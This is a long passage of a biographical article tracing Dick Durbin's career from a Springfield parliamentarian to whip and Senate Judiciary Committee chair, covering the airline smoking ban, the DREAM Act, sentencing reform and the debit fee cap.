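# The career of Senator Dick Durbin, from Springfield lawyer to Senate Judiciary Committee leader

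## Springfield and the US House, 1966–1996

Richard J. "Dick" Durbin (born November 21, 1944) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician from Illinois. He served in the US House of Representatives from January 1983 to January 1997 and has served in the US Senate since then; his term ends on January 3, 2027. Since 2005 he has been Senate Democratic Whip, the second-ranking Democrat in the chamber, who counts and gathers votes. "Counting noses is THE job," he told the Illinois Times in 2021. The whip is called the majority whip when Democrats control the Senate and the minority whip when they do not. Durbin chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee from 2021 to 2025 and has since been its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The chair comes from the majority party and sets the committee's agenda. The committee examines nominees for federal judgeships, oversees the Justice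 Department, and handles bills on crime, immigration and civil procedure.

### Learning the trade in Springfield

Durbin grew up in East St. Louis, in southwestern Illinois. His mother had come to the United States from Lithuania at age two. His father smoked two packs of Camels a day and died of lung cancer at 53, when Durbin was 14. Durbin earned a bachelor's degree in 1966 and a law degree in 1969, both from Georgetown University in Washington, according to *Biographical Facts*, from Senator Dick Durbin's office.

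Durbin interned for Paul Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois, in his last year of college. Douglas then gave him a job on his 1966 re-election campaign. In the University of Illinois at Chicago's oral history *Senator Richard J. Durbin* (2014), Durbin said that Douglas "rescued me from another summer working in a slaughterhouse". Douglas lost, but during the campaign Durbin met Paul Simon, then a state senator, and their friendship shaped the next thirty years of his career. Simon gave him his first job out of law school, sent him to run a campaign for the first time, and eventually vacated the Senate seat that Durbin now holds.

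Durbin got the job offer in 1969, when Simon was lieutenant governor. He had a wife, a baby, a second child on the way and almost no money. He told Chooljian in *Where was Senator Dick Durbin at 25?* that he skipped his graduation to get on the payroll sooner and slept in the back of a rented truck on the drive to Springfield, the state capital.

Under the Illinois constitution of the time, the lieutenant governor presided over the state Senate, so Simon needed a parliamentarian to advise him on its rules, such as whether a motion was in order or which question the members had to vote on first. He made Durbin both parliamentarian and his own legal counsel. Durbin had not learned any of this in law school. "I didn't know what I was doing," he said in an interview for IPM News' *'It hurts'* (2026). By his account, he learned quickly, and after watching the members closely for a while, he began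 to think he was as smart and as experienced as some of them.

Durbin learned campaigning by managing a statewide race in 1970. Chicago Mayor Richard J. Daley, who ran the city's Democratic organization, wanted to win back young voters after the violent 1968 Democratic convention, so he picked Michael Bakalis, a young history professor, to run for state superintendent of schools. By June the campaign was failing. Lieutenant Governor Paul Simon sent Durbin, who had never managed a campaign, to take over its staff of about six.

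In the University of Illinois at Chicago interview, Durbin described going with Bakalis to ask Daley for money. Without mentioning money, Daley went through a list of prominent Greek Americans and asked whether each was "proud of your candidacy". Bakalis admitted that one, John Kringas, was not. The next morning Kringas was at the campaign office door with doughnuts and a check. In September City Hall, which had polls the campaign could not afford, offered $100,000 for television advertisements, more than Bakalis had raised in the whole race. Bakalis won. The story rests on Durbin's memory 44 years later, and his polished telling suggests he has practiced it, but it explains how a downstate staff lawyer made friends in the Chicago party.

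Durbin was counsel to the state Senate's Judiciary Committee from 1972 to 1982, according to Infoplease's congressional biography, *Richard Joseph DURBIN, Congress, IL (1944)*. One of the chairmen he served under was Richard M. Daley, the Chicago mayor's son and later mayor himself. Durbin seems to have remained the state Senate's parliamentarian as well, since a magazine still gave him that title in late 1982. During these years he also practiced law, taught medical law at Southern Illinois University's medical school in Springfield from 1978, and owned a share of a bar called Crow's Mill School.

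### Two defeats and a narrow win

Durbin first ran for office in 1976, when he lost a race for the state senate. He had lived in Springfield for six or seven years and, as he told IPM News, "nobody knew who I was and I had no money".

In 1978 Bakalis ran for governor against the Republican incumbent, James Thompson. He could not find a running mate because nobody thought Thompson could be beaten, so he called Durbin, his old campaign manager, who became the candidate for lieutenant governor. Durbin spent most of the campaign trying to get noticed, and he later called himself the answer to the hardest trivia question in Illinois history. At Chicago's St. Patrick's Day parade, he arrived half an hour early to claim a place in the front row, but better-known Democrats and their helpers pushed him back to about the tenth. Bakalis and Durbin lost the election.

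Durbin had lost both his previous races when he challenged Paul Findley in 1982. Findley, a Republican newspaper publisher, had held the 20th Congressional District in west-central Illinois for 22 years. Durbin won by 1,410 votes, or 0.7 percentage points, with 100,758 votes to Findley's 99,348, according to Akashic's *IL-20 — 1982 U.S. House election*.

Illinois lost two House seats after the 1980 census, and a federal court approved new district lines drawn by Democratic mapmakers, according to Hipsman and Springer's *1984 congressional elections*. The new map removed Jacksonville, Findley's old hometown, from his district and added Decatur. In *They Dare to Speak Out* (1985), Findley described Decatur as the city with the highest unemployment in the nation and judged that his district had gone from marginally to substantially Democratic.

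Durbin also campaigned on the recession, pointing to unemployment and farmers' money troubles, and asked voters to send President Reagan a message. The timing helped him. Fiat-Allis, a maker of construction machinery in Springfield, was due to lay off some 1,600 workers three days after the election because Reagan had imposed sanctions over a Soviet gas pipeline. Caterpillar's business in Decatur was already suffering. *Dems lead delegation, 12-10*, a December report in the magazine *Illinois Issues*, attributed Findley's defeat mainly to the recession and the sanctions. Time's *Election '82* (1982) reached a similar conclusion, naming Reagan's budget cuts as the deciding issue.

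The explanation for Findley's defeat that became famous is opposition from supporters of Israel. Findley had met Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), in 1978 and had urged the US government to talk to him. Supporters of Israel across the country gave money to Findley's opponents. After the election Thomas Dine, head of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington, claimed credit for the result. He said his side had brought in 150 students to knock on doors, and later estimated that Jewish donors had given $685,000 of the $750,000 Durbin raised.

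Findley had good reason to blame the lobby and wrote a book about it, but he called its effort "only one of several factors". His supporters had raised almost exactly as much money as Durbin's. Some of Findley's money came from oil companies and firms with business in Arab countries. JTA's *Focus on Issues the Name of the Game Is PACs* accused the lobby's critics of leaving this out.

The 1980 race offers a rough test of the donors' influence. Findley's opponent that year, David Robinson, drew on the same national network of donors, and each side spent about $600,000, but Findley won with 56% of the vote. The donors were about as hostile to him in 1982, but the district map and the unemployment rate had changed. Nearby races also suggest that factors other than the donors hurt Republicans that year. Robert Michel, the House Republican leader, had no quarrel with AIPAC, yet he won his Peoria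 seat with only 51.6%. A Democrat also took a Republican seat around Rock Island and Moline.

Findley's 1980 and 1982 races differed in other ways. Reagan headed the Republican ticket in 1980, and Findley thought Durbin was a more experienced and more popular opponent than Robinson. A coalition of union, consumer and activist groups also organized for Durbin. Any of these factors could have accounted for his 1,410-vote margin. Most likely, the new district lines and the recession made the seat winnable, and the donors enabled Durbin, who had lost two earlier races, to compete on equal terms. AIPAC's larger claim deserves some suspicion, since a lobby benefits when people believe it can unseat its critics.

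Durbin and Findley barely spoke for several years. They later became friends, and in 2012 Findley invited Durbin to speak at Illinois College, Findley's alma mater.

### The smoking ban

When Durbin arrived in Washington, congressional staff asked him to choose a retirement plan, and he asked which one suited somebody who expected to lose the next election. He won the next six, most of them easily. *Richard Durbin*, a 1991 profile by Peter Ellertsen, reported that he routinely took 65% or more of the vote in a district that had voted for Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Durbin was liberal on foreign policy and most social issues, and he looked after the local economy by supporting ethanol, sugar quotas that helped the makers of corn sweetener, and federal money for railroads.

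That money came through the Appropriations Committee, which writes the government's spending bills. Durbin credited his seat there to Dan Rostenkowski, a powerful Chicago Democrat who asked him to "remember Chicago" in return. Durbin also used the seat to pass the law he was best known for as a congressman.

In 1986 Durbin arrived late for a flight from Phoenix to Chicago and got a middle seat in the smoking section. He asked the woman at the United Airlines counter whether she could do anything about it, and she said that she couldn't but a congressman could. On board he noticed an older passenger and a mother with a baby a few rows ahead, who were breathing the same air although they were officially in the non-smoking section. *Durbin Marks 36TH Anniversary of Banning Smoking on Airplanes*, from Durbin's office, includes a Senate speech in which he retold the story and connected it with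 his father's death.

Durbin limited his proposed smoking ban to flights of two hours or less instead of seeking a total ban. Martin Sabo of Minnesota, a chain smoker who served with him on Appropriations, had the power to stop the measure, so Durbin asked him how long he could go without a cigarette, and Sabo said two hours. House rules generally keep new policy out of spending bills, and the leaders of both parties opposed the ban. But Claude Pepper, chair of the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments reach the floor, let Durbin offer his amendment against the Speaker's wishes. It also helped that most of Durbin's colleagues flew home regularly, and many told him privately that they hated the smoke.

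Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey, who chaired the subcommittee on transportation spending, took up the cause in the Senate. The ban applied to flights of two hours or less, which made up 80% of domestic flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Bans Smoking on Short Domestic Flights*. Congress passed it as part of a larger spending bill in the last hours of its 1987 session. The ban took effect on April 23, 1988, and ran for two years, according to the Northern Star's *Short-flight smoking ban receives OK in Congress*.

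Because the two-hour rule was due to expire, Congress fought over it again in 1989. The House voted to make the rule permanent, while the Senate voted to ban smoking on every domestic flight. When members from both chambers met in October to settle the difference, the House delegation first voted 6 to 4 against the Senate's version, and Lautenberg seemed ready to walk out. Sabo then worked out a compromise with Durbin's help and won over five of the six opponents, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Durbin's explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *Smoking Ban Is Durbin's Crusade* was that the tobacco lobby expected to lose if the whole House voted on the question.

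The compromise banned smoking on all flights within the continental United States, and on flights to and from Alaska and Hawaii scheduled for six hours or less. Durbin counted 28 exempt flights out of some 17,500 daily domestic flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Extend Ban on Smoking*. The wider ban began in February 1990. A smoking ban on international flights from the United States followed in 2000, according to *Clear Skies and Grey Areas*, a study of flight attendants' exposure to smoke.

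Cabin crews had the most to gain from the ban. *Legacy health effects among never smokers exposed to occupational secondhand smoke* cites a 1986 National Academy of Sciences finding that a full-time flight attendant took in as much secondhand smoke as someone living with a pack-a-day smoker. Crews and health organizations had campaigned for decades before Durbin's flight from Phoenix, and he has shared the credit with them. He also credits the law with wider effects, saying that once people accepted that smoke was dangerous on a plane, they asked why it was safe in an office or a restaurant. That is plausible and fits the order of events, but his office also credits tobacco taxes and better knowledge of the risks for the fall in smoking, and the ban's own share is unknown.

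### The change on abortion

Durbin entered Congress as an opponent of abortion. In January 1982 he was master of ceremonies at the Springfield Right to Life committee's annual event for the fifth time. That year he also wrote to newspapers in the district that he opposed "abortion on demand". Creators' *When Dick Durbin Defended the Right to Life*, a critic's syndicated column, quotes the letters. Findley, his Republican opponent, was more moderate on the issue.

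Accounts conflict on when Durbin reversed his position on abortion, and some place the change in his second Senate term, which began in 2003. The evidence from the time points to 1989. In a letter that year he still wrote, "I believe we should end abortion on demand," and said that he had voted accordingly at every opportunity. But Ellertsen's April 1991 profile reports that since 1989 Durbin had voted for amendments easing restrictions in cases of rape or incest. In 1989, federal law allowed government money for an abortion only when the pregnancy endangered the woman's life. The Senate voted that September to add rape and incest, while the House bill kept the old rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

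Anti-abortion groups had doubted him earlier. In 1985, the National Right to Life Committee counted only three of seven votes as on its side, and said those were the least controversial. First Things' *How Sen. Durbin Shifted on Abortion*, by a writer from Illinois Right to Life, treats that record as the first sign of betrayal. By 1991 the lobby was calling him a "wolf in sheep's clothing", partly because he supported family planning.

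Durbin has given two compatible reasons for changing his position on abortion. On television in 2005, he said he had been discouraged to find that opponents of abortion in Washington also opposed family planning and would accept no exceptions for rape, incest or extreme medical cases. He had concluded that the government should respect *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion, though he would still try to dissuade a woman in his own family from having one. At a Senate hearing in 2022, Republicans Ted Cruz and Mike Lee read his 1989 letter back to him. Durbin answered that after meeting two young women who were victims of rape and incest, he was unwilling to pass a law for every woman in America. "At that point I made my break," he said, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *As Dick Durbin Condemns Abortion Restrictions In Senate Hearing*.

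Durbin probably did not change his position on abortion all at once. The votes that Ellertsen described concerned exceptions, which did not amount to defending *Roe*, and Durbin seems to have come to defend it over the following years. Among his critics, Cruz said that Democrats had come to fear the voters on abortion. The First Things writer argued on religious grounds that a Catholic cannot accept contraception and still wholly oppose abortion, and that Durbin's middle position was therefore never stable.

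It is hard to tell whether ambition played a part in Durbin's shift on abortion. In 1989 he also ran for vice chairman of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House leadership post, and lost badly. A stricter line on abortion would not have helped him among House Democrats. He had much less reason to shift to please his own district, which was conservative and already re-electing him by wide margins. He told Ellertsen in 1991 that he had no plans to run statewide again and would drive a taxi at night to keep the job he had. Five years later Simon retired from the US Senate, and Durbin ran for his seat.

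## The Senate and the whip's office, 1996–2020

Durbin won the March 1996 Democratic primary with 64.9% of the vote. His main opponent, Pat Quinn, a former state treasurer who later became governor, received 29.5%. In the Republican primary, Al Salvi, a conservative state representative, upset Lieutenant Governor Bob Kustra, the party organization's favorite. An October 1996 article on Illinois Periodicals Online described Salvi and Durbin as ideological opposites and expressed doubt that Illinois, which usually prefers centrists in statewide races, was ready for a hard turn to the right.

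Durbin won the 1996 Senate election with 2,384,028 votes (56.1%) to Salvi's 1,728,824 (40.7%), a margin of 15.4 points, according to the Federal Election Commission's *1996 U.S. Senate Results*. Ballotpedia's *Sen. Dick Durbin announces he will not seek re-election* (2025) gives the result as 54% to 37%. Those are the shares that Bill Clinton and Bob Dole won in Illinois in that year's presidential election, so someone may have copied the figures from the wrong race.

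### The vote against the Iraq war

In the fall of 2002 President George W. Bush asked Congress to authorize war against Iraq, arguing that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Durbin, who was up for re-election that November, called the request poorly timed and poorly reasoned (Weber, 2002) and warned that invading without clear support from allies could provoke terrorism against the United States. He also distrusted the schedule. "The object is to put members on record before the election," he said in a news article kept by the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky.

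Durbin had another reason, which he could not fully explain at the time because the evidence was classified. He sat on the Intelligence Committee, and he told IPM News in 2026 that when the committee asked the administration to prove the claims it was so certain of, the administration could not. In public, he argued about the wording of the resolution instead.

The 2002 Iraq resolution allowed the president to use force against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq". Durbin proposed an amendment to limit this to an imminent threat from Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Authorization of the Use of United States Armed Forces Against Iraq* (2002), he said that North Korea, Iran, Syria and Libya were threats too, and asked which of them the United States should invade, and when. His examples of an imminent threat included a shipment of nuclear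 material to Iraq and a transfer of weapons to terrorists. He also spoke of a friend's son, Christian Porter, a Marine killed by friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War.

Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, replied that intelligence agencies could hardly ever tell when an attack was imminent, because men like Saddam hid their plans. Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, compared Iraq to a bomb with a hidden timer. Their objection to Durbin's test was reasonable, but it assumed that Iraq had the weapons the administration had described. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of them. Durbin's doubts about the evidence turned out to be right, whether or not "imminent" was a good rule for going to war.

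His amendment lost, 30 to 70. Nine of the senators who supported it, including John Kerry and Chuck Schumer, later voted for the war. The resolution passed 77 to 23 on October 11, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 617*. Durbin remembers the 23 opponents as 22 Democrats and one Republican, but the roll call lists 21 Democrats, the Republican Lincoln Chafee, and Jim Jeffords, an independent who sat with the Democrats. His vote did Durbin no visible harm in Illinois, where he won a second term by 22 points a month later.

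### Becoming whip

Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, made Durbin an assistant whip in 1998. Daschle lost his South Dakota seat in November 2004, and Harry Reid of Nevada, the whip, moved up to leader. Byron Dorgan of North Dakota wanted to replace him as whip and had more seniority than Durbin, but colleagues had criticized Dorgan for siding with Republicans on a vote the year before, according to Fox News' *Reid Promotion Opens Another Dem Spot*.

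Within three days of the election, Durbin had promises from a majority of Senate Democrats. Dorgan stepped aside rather than divide a party that had just lost four seats (Roll Call, *Durbin Locks Up Votes for Minority Whip*, 2004). Durbin also complemented Reid, who was soft-spoken and opposed abortion. Durbin was more liberal, came from the Midwest and was good on television (UPI, 2004).

Durbin's fluency got him into trouble within six months. On June 14, 2005, he read aloud on the Senate floor from an FBI agent's e-mail about the American prison at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. The agent had seen detainees chained to the floor in a fetal position for 18 hours or more without food or water, some in extreme heat or cold. Durbin said that anyone who heard this without knowing its source would think it was the work of Nazis, Soviet prison camps or a regime like Pol Pot's in Cambodia.

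Republicans and the White House accused him of slandering American troops, and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, objected to the Nazi comparison. Chicago's mayor, Richard M. Daley, called the remarks a disgrace. Durbin had once been counsel to Daley's committee in Springfield. A week later Durbin apologized on the floor, close to tears. "Some may believe that my remarks crossed the line," he said, and he offered them his "heartfelt apologies". He apologized for the comparison and for any slight to soldiers or Holocaust survivors, but he did not retract the agent's account that had prompted his remarks.

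Durbin kept his post, and the next year he used his standing to promote the other senator from Illinois, Barack Obama, whom he had introduced at the 2004 Democratic convention. By his own account to IPM News, Durbin privately told Obama in 2006 to run for president, since he was young enough to try again if he lost. Obama was worried about his two small daughters, and older Black voters had told him that someone would kill him if he ran. Durbin said he would give him time to think, but 48 hours later he publicly announced his support. He says he was the first senator to back Obama and for 14 months the only one. The choice meant opposing Hillary Clinton, a friend of many years.

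### Counting votes for Reid and Schumer

Durbin was minority whip from 2005 to 2007, majority whip until 2015, and minority whip again until January 2021. Besides counting votes, the whip leads the party's daily work on the Senate floor and keeps track of bills, according to NBC Chicago. The counting matters because cloture, the vote to end debate on a bill, normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. A party with 55 seats can therefore control the Senate but still be unable to pass most of its bills.

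Durbin had no votes to spare in December 2009, when Reid needed all 60 members of the Democratic caucus to get President Obama's health care law past a Republican filibuster, and all 60 voted to end debate. From 2017, under Schumer, Durbin more often had to hold Democrats together against Republican bills. That July, all 48 members of the caucus and three Republicans voted against repealing parts of the health care law, and the repeal failed by 49 to 51.

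Reid announced in March 2015 that he would retire, and Schumer, then the third-ranking Democrat, succeeded him as leader, although Durbin ranked second. Schumer had run the party's Senate campaigns in 2006 and 2008, when Democrats gained many seats, and colleagues' gratitude helped him overtake Durbin, PBS reported in 2015. Senators who owed their seats partly to Schumer's fundraising could now vote for leader. Reid was also closer to Schumer than to Durbin, and often said that he and Schumer spoke several times a day. He told Schumer of his plans at about eight on a Thursday evening but did not reach Durbin until about eleven the next morning, according to Government Executive's *Change Is Coming in the Senate Democratic Leadership* (2015).

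Durbin, who had guessed the news by then, took Schumer aside during an all-night budget session and told him that Reid was probably about to retire. He said he would not run for leader and would support Schumer, telling him, "You've earned this." Counting votes was Durbin's job as whip, and he had probably counted the votes for leader. If Reid's call came when Government Executive says it did, Schumer already knew about the retirement.

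The two men had shared a house in Washington for years, but they soon disagreed in public about what else they had said that night. According to The Daily Herald's *Patty Murray at center of Senate spat* (2015), Durbin's spokesman told reporters that the senators had agreed to support each other and shaken hands on it. Schumer's spokesman denied that Schumer had promised anything. GantNews quoted him as saying, "That didn't happen, and they know it."

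No witness settled the question, which mattered because Patty Murray of Washington, the fourth-ranking Democrat, was considering a run for whip. Durbin's staff said that Reid privately backed Durbin. Reid said in an interview that he would not take sides and advised everyone to "sit down, relax", according to the Press Herald. In November 2016 the Democrats elected Schumer leader and kept Durbin as whip. Fox 32 Chicago's *Dick Durbin remains Senate's No. 2 Dem; won't challenge Rauner* reported that Durbin also ruled out a run for governor of Illinois, saying that many people had urged him to stay in the Senate after Donald Trump's election. His colleagues re-elected him whip in 2020, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2020).

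### The DREAM Act

Durbin's best-known bill, the DREAM Act, began with Tereza Lee, a Chicago teenager and gifted pianist whose parents had brought her to the United States as a small child. She wanted to apply to music schools but had no legal status and no practical legal way to get it without leaving the country. In 2001 Durbin and Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, began promoting the bill, which would give people like her a path to citizenship.

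The terms have changed over the years. The version that came before the Senate in 2007 covered people who had arrived before turning 16, had lived in the country for at least five years and had finished high school. They would get conditional status for six years. Those who completed two years of college or military service in that time could become permanent residents, and later apply for citizenship. About 2.5 million people could gain permanent residency under Durbin's more recent proposal, according to an estimate in Roll Call's *He's retiring from the Senate. What will happen to his 'dream'?* (2026).

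Opponents argued that the bill would reward illegal border crossings. Durbin's answer is that the children "were in the back seat of the car" and had made no choice that the bill could reward. This answers the question of blame but not of incentives, since a parent might still cross the border hoping to give a child a better future. The five-year residence rule was meant to exclude new arrivals, but opponents doubted that Congress would hold to any such limit. They could point to 1986, when Congress legalized almost three million people and illegal immigration continued.

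In October 2007 the DREAM Act fell eight votes short of cloture, 52 to 44. Durbin came closer in December 2010, after the House had passed a version, but the Senate vote of 55 to 41 was still five short. Three Republicans supported the bill and five Democrats opposed it, so Durbin would have won if those five had voted yes. Most of them came from conservative states where a yes vote carried a political risk, and a whip has little to offer a colleague in return for taking it.

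Durbin had already started looking for an option that did not require Congress to act. In April 2010 he became the first member of Congress to ask the Obama administration to stop deporting the young people known as Dreamers, according to his official biography from the Senate Judiciary Committee. In 2012 the administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which gave those who qualified a work permit and protection from deportation for renewable two-year periods. DACA did not lead to citizenship, and a later president could try to end it.

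The best chance for a permanent law came in 2013. Durbin joined Schumer, two other Democrats and four Republicans, including John McCain, Marco Rubio and Lindsey Graham, in a "gang of eight" that met weekly for months and took on one disputed issue at a time. Their bill offered most unauthorized immigrants a path to citizenship, with a faster one for Dreamers, and provided much more money for border security. It passed the Senate by 68 to 32, but House Republican leaders never brought it to a vote.

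Durbin raised the DREAM Act with Trump at a lunch after Trump's inauguration in 2017. Durbin remembers Trump telling him, "We'll take care of those kids." That September the administration moved to end DACA. The Supreme Court blocked the attempt in June 2020 because the administration had not properly justified it, but left it free to try again. Durbin, who has told Dreamers' stories on the Senate floor more than 150 times, kept telling them, with their photographs beside him and usually to an almost empty chamber.

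### Crack and powder cocaine

Durbin had more success with drug sentences, where he helped undo a law he had voted for. In 1986 Congress set mandatory minimum prison terms for drug dealing based on the weight of the drug. Five grams of crack cocaine brought at least five years in prison, and 50 grams brought at least ten. The same sentences required 100 times as much powder cocaine, although crack is made from powder and the two have similar effects. About four in five people sentenced in federal court for crack were Black.

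Durbin first proposed punishing crack and powder cocaine offenses alike. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican and former prosecutor, agreed that the sentencing gap was too wide but would not eliminate it, and they settled on a ratio of about 18 to 1. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the amount of crack that triggered a five-year mandatory minimum from 5 grams to 28, and the amount for a ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. It left the powder thresholds unchanged.

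The change removed the five-year mandatory minimum for someone caught selling 20 grams of crack. For 50 grams, it cut the minimum from ten years to five. Selling 50 grams of powder cocaine carried no mandatory minimum before or after 2010. The compromise therefore shortened many sentences and reduced the disparity between crack and powder without ending it.

It also did nothing for most people already in prison. A dealer with an earlier drug felony who received the 20-year minimum for 50 grams in 2005 still had to serve it, while a dealer with the same record and the same amount in 2012 faced a minimum of ten years. Durbin worked for several years with Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, on a broader bill that would fix this.

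In May 2018 the House passed the First Step Act, which dealt with prison programs and early release but did not change sentencing law. Trump's White House supported it. Durbin opposed it in that form, and Grassley insisted on adding changes to sentencing. Durbin was taking a risk, because advocates for prisoners feared that the demand would keep the bill from becoming law.

The final version, with Durbin as lead Democratic sponsor, passed the Senate 87 to 12, and Trump signed it that December. It let prisoners sentenced under the old crack thresholds ask a judge for a shorter term, and thousands received one. It also shortened some mandatory minimums for repeat drug offenders, including one that fell from life to 25 years.

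### The debit card fee cap

In 2010 Durbin added a limit on debit card fees to the Dodd-Frank Act, the law Congress passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The limit, which people in banking and retail still call the Durbin amendment, applies to interchange, the part of a store's card fees that goes to the bank that issued the card. Visa and Mastercard set interchange, and a store that wants to accept their cards has little power to bargain.

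The amendment required the Federal Reserve to keep the fees "reasonable and proportional" to what a transaction costs the bank. It applied only to banks with at least $10 billion in assets. The average fee at the time was about 44 cents. The Fed first proposed a cap of 12 cents, but in 2011 set it at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, with one more cent for banks that take steps against fraud. On a $40 purchase, the cap is 24 cents, including the extra cent.

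Banks fought hard to stop Durbin's fee cap before it took effect. In June 2011, 54 senators voted to delay it, but the proposal needed 60 votes, so the cap survived. The DREAM Act had fallen short of the same threshold six months earlier.

Durbin argued that stores would pass their savings on to customers. Banks said that stores would keep the money and that customers would pay more for their accounts. The evidence mostly supports the banks, at least on prices. Wang, Schwartz and Mitchell surveyed merchants for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in 2014 and found that very few reported cutting prices, while more than a fifth had raised them. Some stores were paying higher fees than before, because card networks ended many of their discounts on small purchases once the law limited what they could charge on large ones. The fee on a $2 coffee could rise from about 8 cents to 22.

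The economists Mukharlyamov and Sarin found that large banks made up much of their lost income by charging more for checking accounts, and that free accounts became much scarcer. Supporters of the cap can fairly reply that the saving on a $40 purchase, about 20 cents or half of one percent, is very hard to detect among ordinary price changes, while a new monthly account fee is easy to see. Retailers clearly gained from the amendment. Shoppers as a group may have gained or lost a little, and customers with small balances probably did worst, because they could least easily avoid the new account fees.

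Retailers also thought the Fed had set the cap too high. They won in a federal trial court in 2013 but lost on appeal the next year. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, later sued over the same rule. Lower courts held that the six-year deadline for a challenge had passed in 2017, the year before the truck stop opened. In July 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed, ruling 6 to 3 that the six years start when a rule first harms the plaintiff.

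The case went back to North Dakota, where a federal judge struck down the Fed's rule in August 2025 because it let banks recover costs that Durbin's amendment does not allow. The judge put the decision on hold, keeping the cap in force while the Fed appealed to the Eighth Circuit. In 2023 the Fed had proposed lowering the cap to about 17 cents on a $40 purchase, but it had not adopted the change when the judge ruled.

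## Chair of the Judiciary Committee, 2021–2024

Durbin got his chance to lead the Judiciary Committee in November 2020, when Dianne Feinstein of California said she would step down as its top Democrat. Activists thought she had been too gentle in that October's hearings on Amy Coney Barrett, Trump's third Supreme Court nominee. Durbin was next in seniority and said at once that he wanted the job. He also planned to remain whip and, at first, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense budget.

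No party rule barred Durbin from leading the Judiciary Democrats while serving as whip, but newer senators were tired of waiting while senior colleagues took the best posts. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, who was next in line for the Judiciary post, proposed a rule that would have made Durbin choose between the two jobs. Tim Kaine of Virginia proposed a milder rule that would have let the whip lead one committee or subcommittee. Some progressive groups preferred Whitehouse because they expected him to fight harder over judges, while a coalition that included civil rights and criminal justice groups supported Durbin, according to The Hill's *Durbin to become top Democrat on Judiciary panel, keep No. 2 spot*.

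Senate Democrats voted by secret ballot that December and approved both of the contradictory proposals. Kaine's won in a second vote, and Durbin gave up the defense subcommittee, as Roll Call's *Senate Democrats’ rules changes restrict top leaders’ committee roles* (2020) reported. Democrats then won two runoff elections in Georgia, which split the Senate 50 to 50 and gave them control through the vice president's tie-breaking vote. In February 2021 Durbin became the first whip of either party to chair the Judiciary Committee.

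### Confirming judges

The president chooses a nominee for a federal judgeship, often after talking with the senators from the state concerned. The committee's staff study the nominee's record and an FBI background report. The nominee answers senators' questions at a public hearing, then answers more in writing, and the committee votes a few weeks later. If most members vote in favor, the majority leader can bring the nomination to the Senate floor, where senators vote first on ending debate (cloture) and then on confirmation. Both votes need only a simple majority. Cloture used to require 60 votes, but Democrats dropped that requirement for lower-court nominees in 2013, and Republicans dropped it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

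In Durbin's first two years as chair, the committee had 11 members from each party, so Republicans could force a tie by voting together. Under the party leaders' agreement for the evenly divided Senate, Schumer could still move a tied nomination out of committee, but only by winning an extra floor vote.

In February 2022, President Biden nominated Ketanji Brown Jackson, an appeals court judge, to the Supreme Court. Durbin presided over four days of hearings in March. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, accused Jackson of being lenient as a trial judge toward men convicted of possessing child sexual abuse images, citing cases in which she sentenced below the federal guidelines. Durbin replied that most federal judges did the same in such cases, and that Congress was partly to blame for not updating the law. If most judges sentence below the guidelines, Hawley's cases are weak evidence that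 Jackson was unusually lenient. The committee tied, 11 to 11, and the Senate confirmed her on April 7 by 53 to 47, with three Republicans in favor. She was the first Black woman and the first former public defender to join the Court.

The 2022 elections gave Democrats a 51st Senate seat and a one-vote majority on the committee. Feinstein, who was still a member, fell ill and was absent from February to May 2023, and nominees without Republican support had to wait for her return.

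By the end of Biden's term the Senate had confirmed 235 judges to lifetime posts, one more than in Trump's first term, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee review of Durbin's chairmanship. They were 187 trial judges, 45 appeals court judges, two judges of the Court of International Trade, and Supreme Court Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. About two-thirds were women, and about two-thirds were people of color. Trump had taken office with 108 vacancies and Biden with 46, so Democrats depended more on judges who retired during the term.

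Trump's appointments still carried more weight because they included three Supreme Court justices and 54 appeals court judges. The appeals courts have the last word in nearly all federal cases, since the Supreme Court hears so few. In November 2024 Schumer gave up on four of Biden's appeals court nominees, who his office said lacked the votes, and in return Republicans stopped delaying votes on a group of trial court nominees. The deal helped Democrats pass Trump's total of 234 judges, but they lost a chance to fill four seats on the more powerful appeals courts.

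### The blue slip

Many progressives thought Durbin could have filled more seats if he had abandoned the blue slip, a form that the committee sends to both senators from a nominee's home state. By custom, a senator can block the nominee by not returning it. Republicans had ended the custom for appeals courts during Trump's first term and confirmed several judges over the objections of Democratic home-state senators. Durbin did not restore it for appeals courts, but he kept it for trial courts, so Republican senators could hold those seats open in their own states. In 2023 Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi blocked Scott Colom, a local prosecutor, although the state's other Republican senator had returned his blue slip.

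Durbin answered that Democrats had used blue slips under Trump to influence the choice of judges in their own states, and would want to do so again under the next Republican president. In 2025 Trump pressed Chuck Grassley, Durbin's successor as chair, to abandon the custom, and Grassley refused. His refusal supports Durbin's argument, though Grassley had long defended the blue slip for trial judges and might have kept it whatever Durbin did. Durbin's decision to keep the blue slip also meant that Biden left vacancies in Republican states for Trump to fill.

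### The Supreme Court inquiry

Durbin had some success overseeing executive agencies. In November 2021, after the Associated Press reported abuse and corruption in the federal Bureau of Prisons, he called for the bureau's director to be replaced, and the director resigned less than two months later. The Supreme Court was much harder to oversee because justices serve for life and Congress has few ways to make them cooperate.

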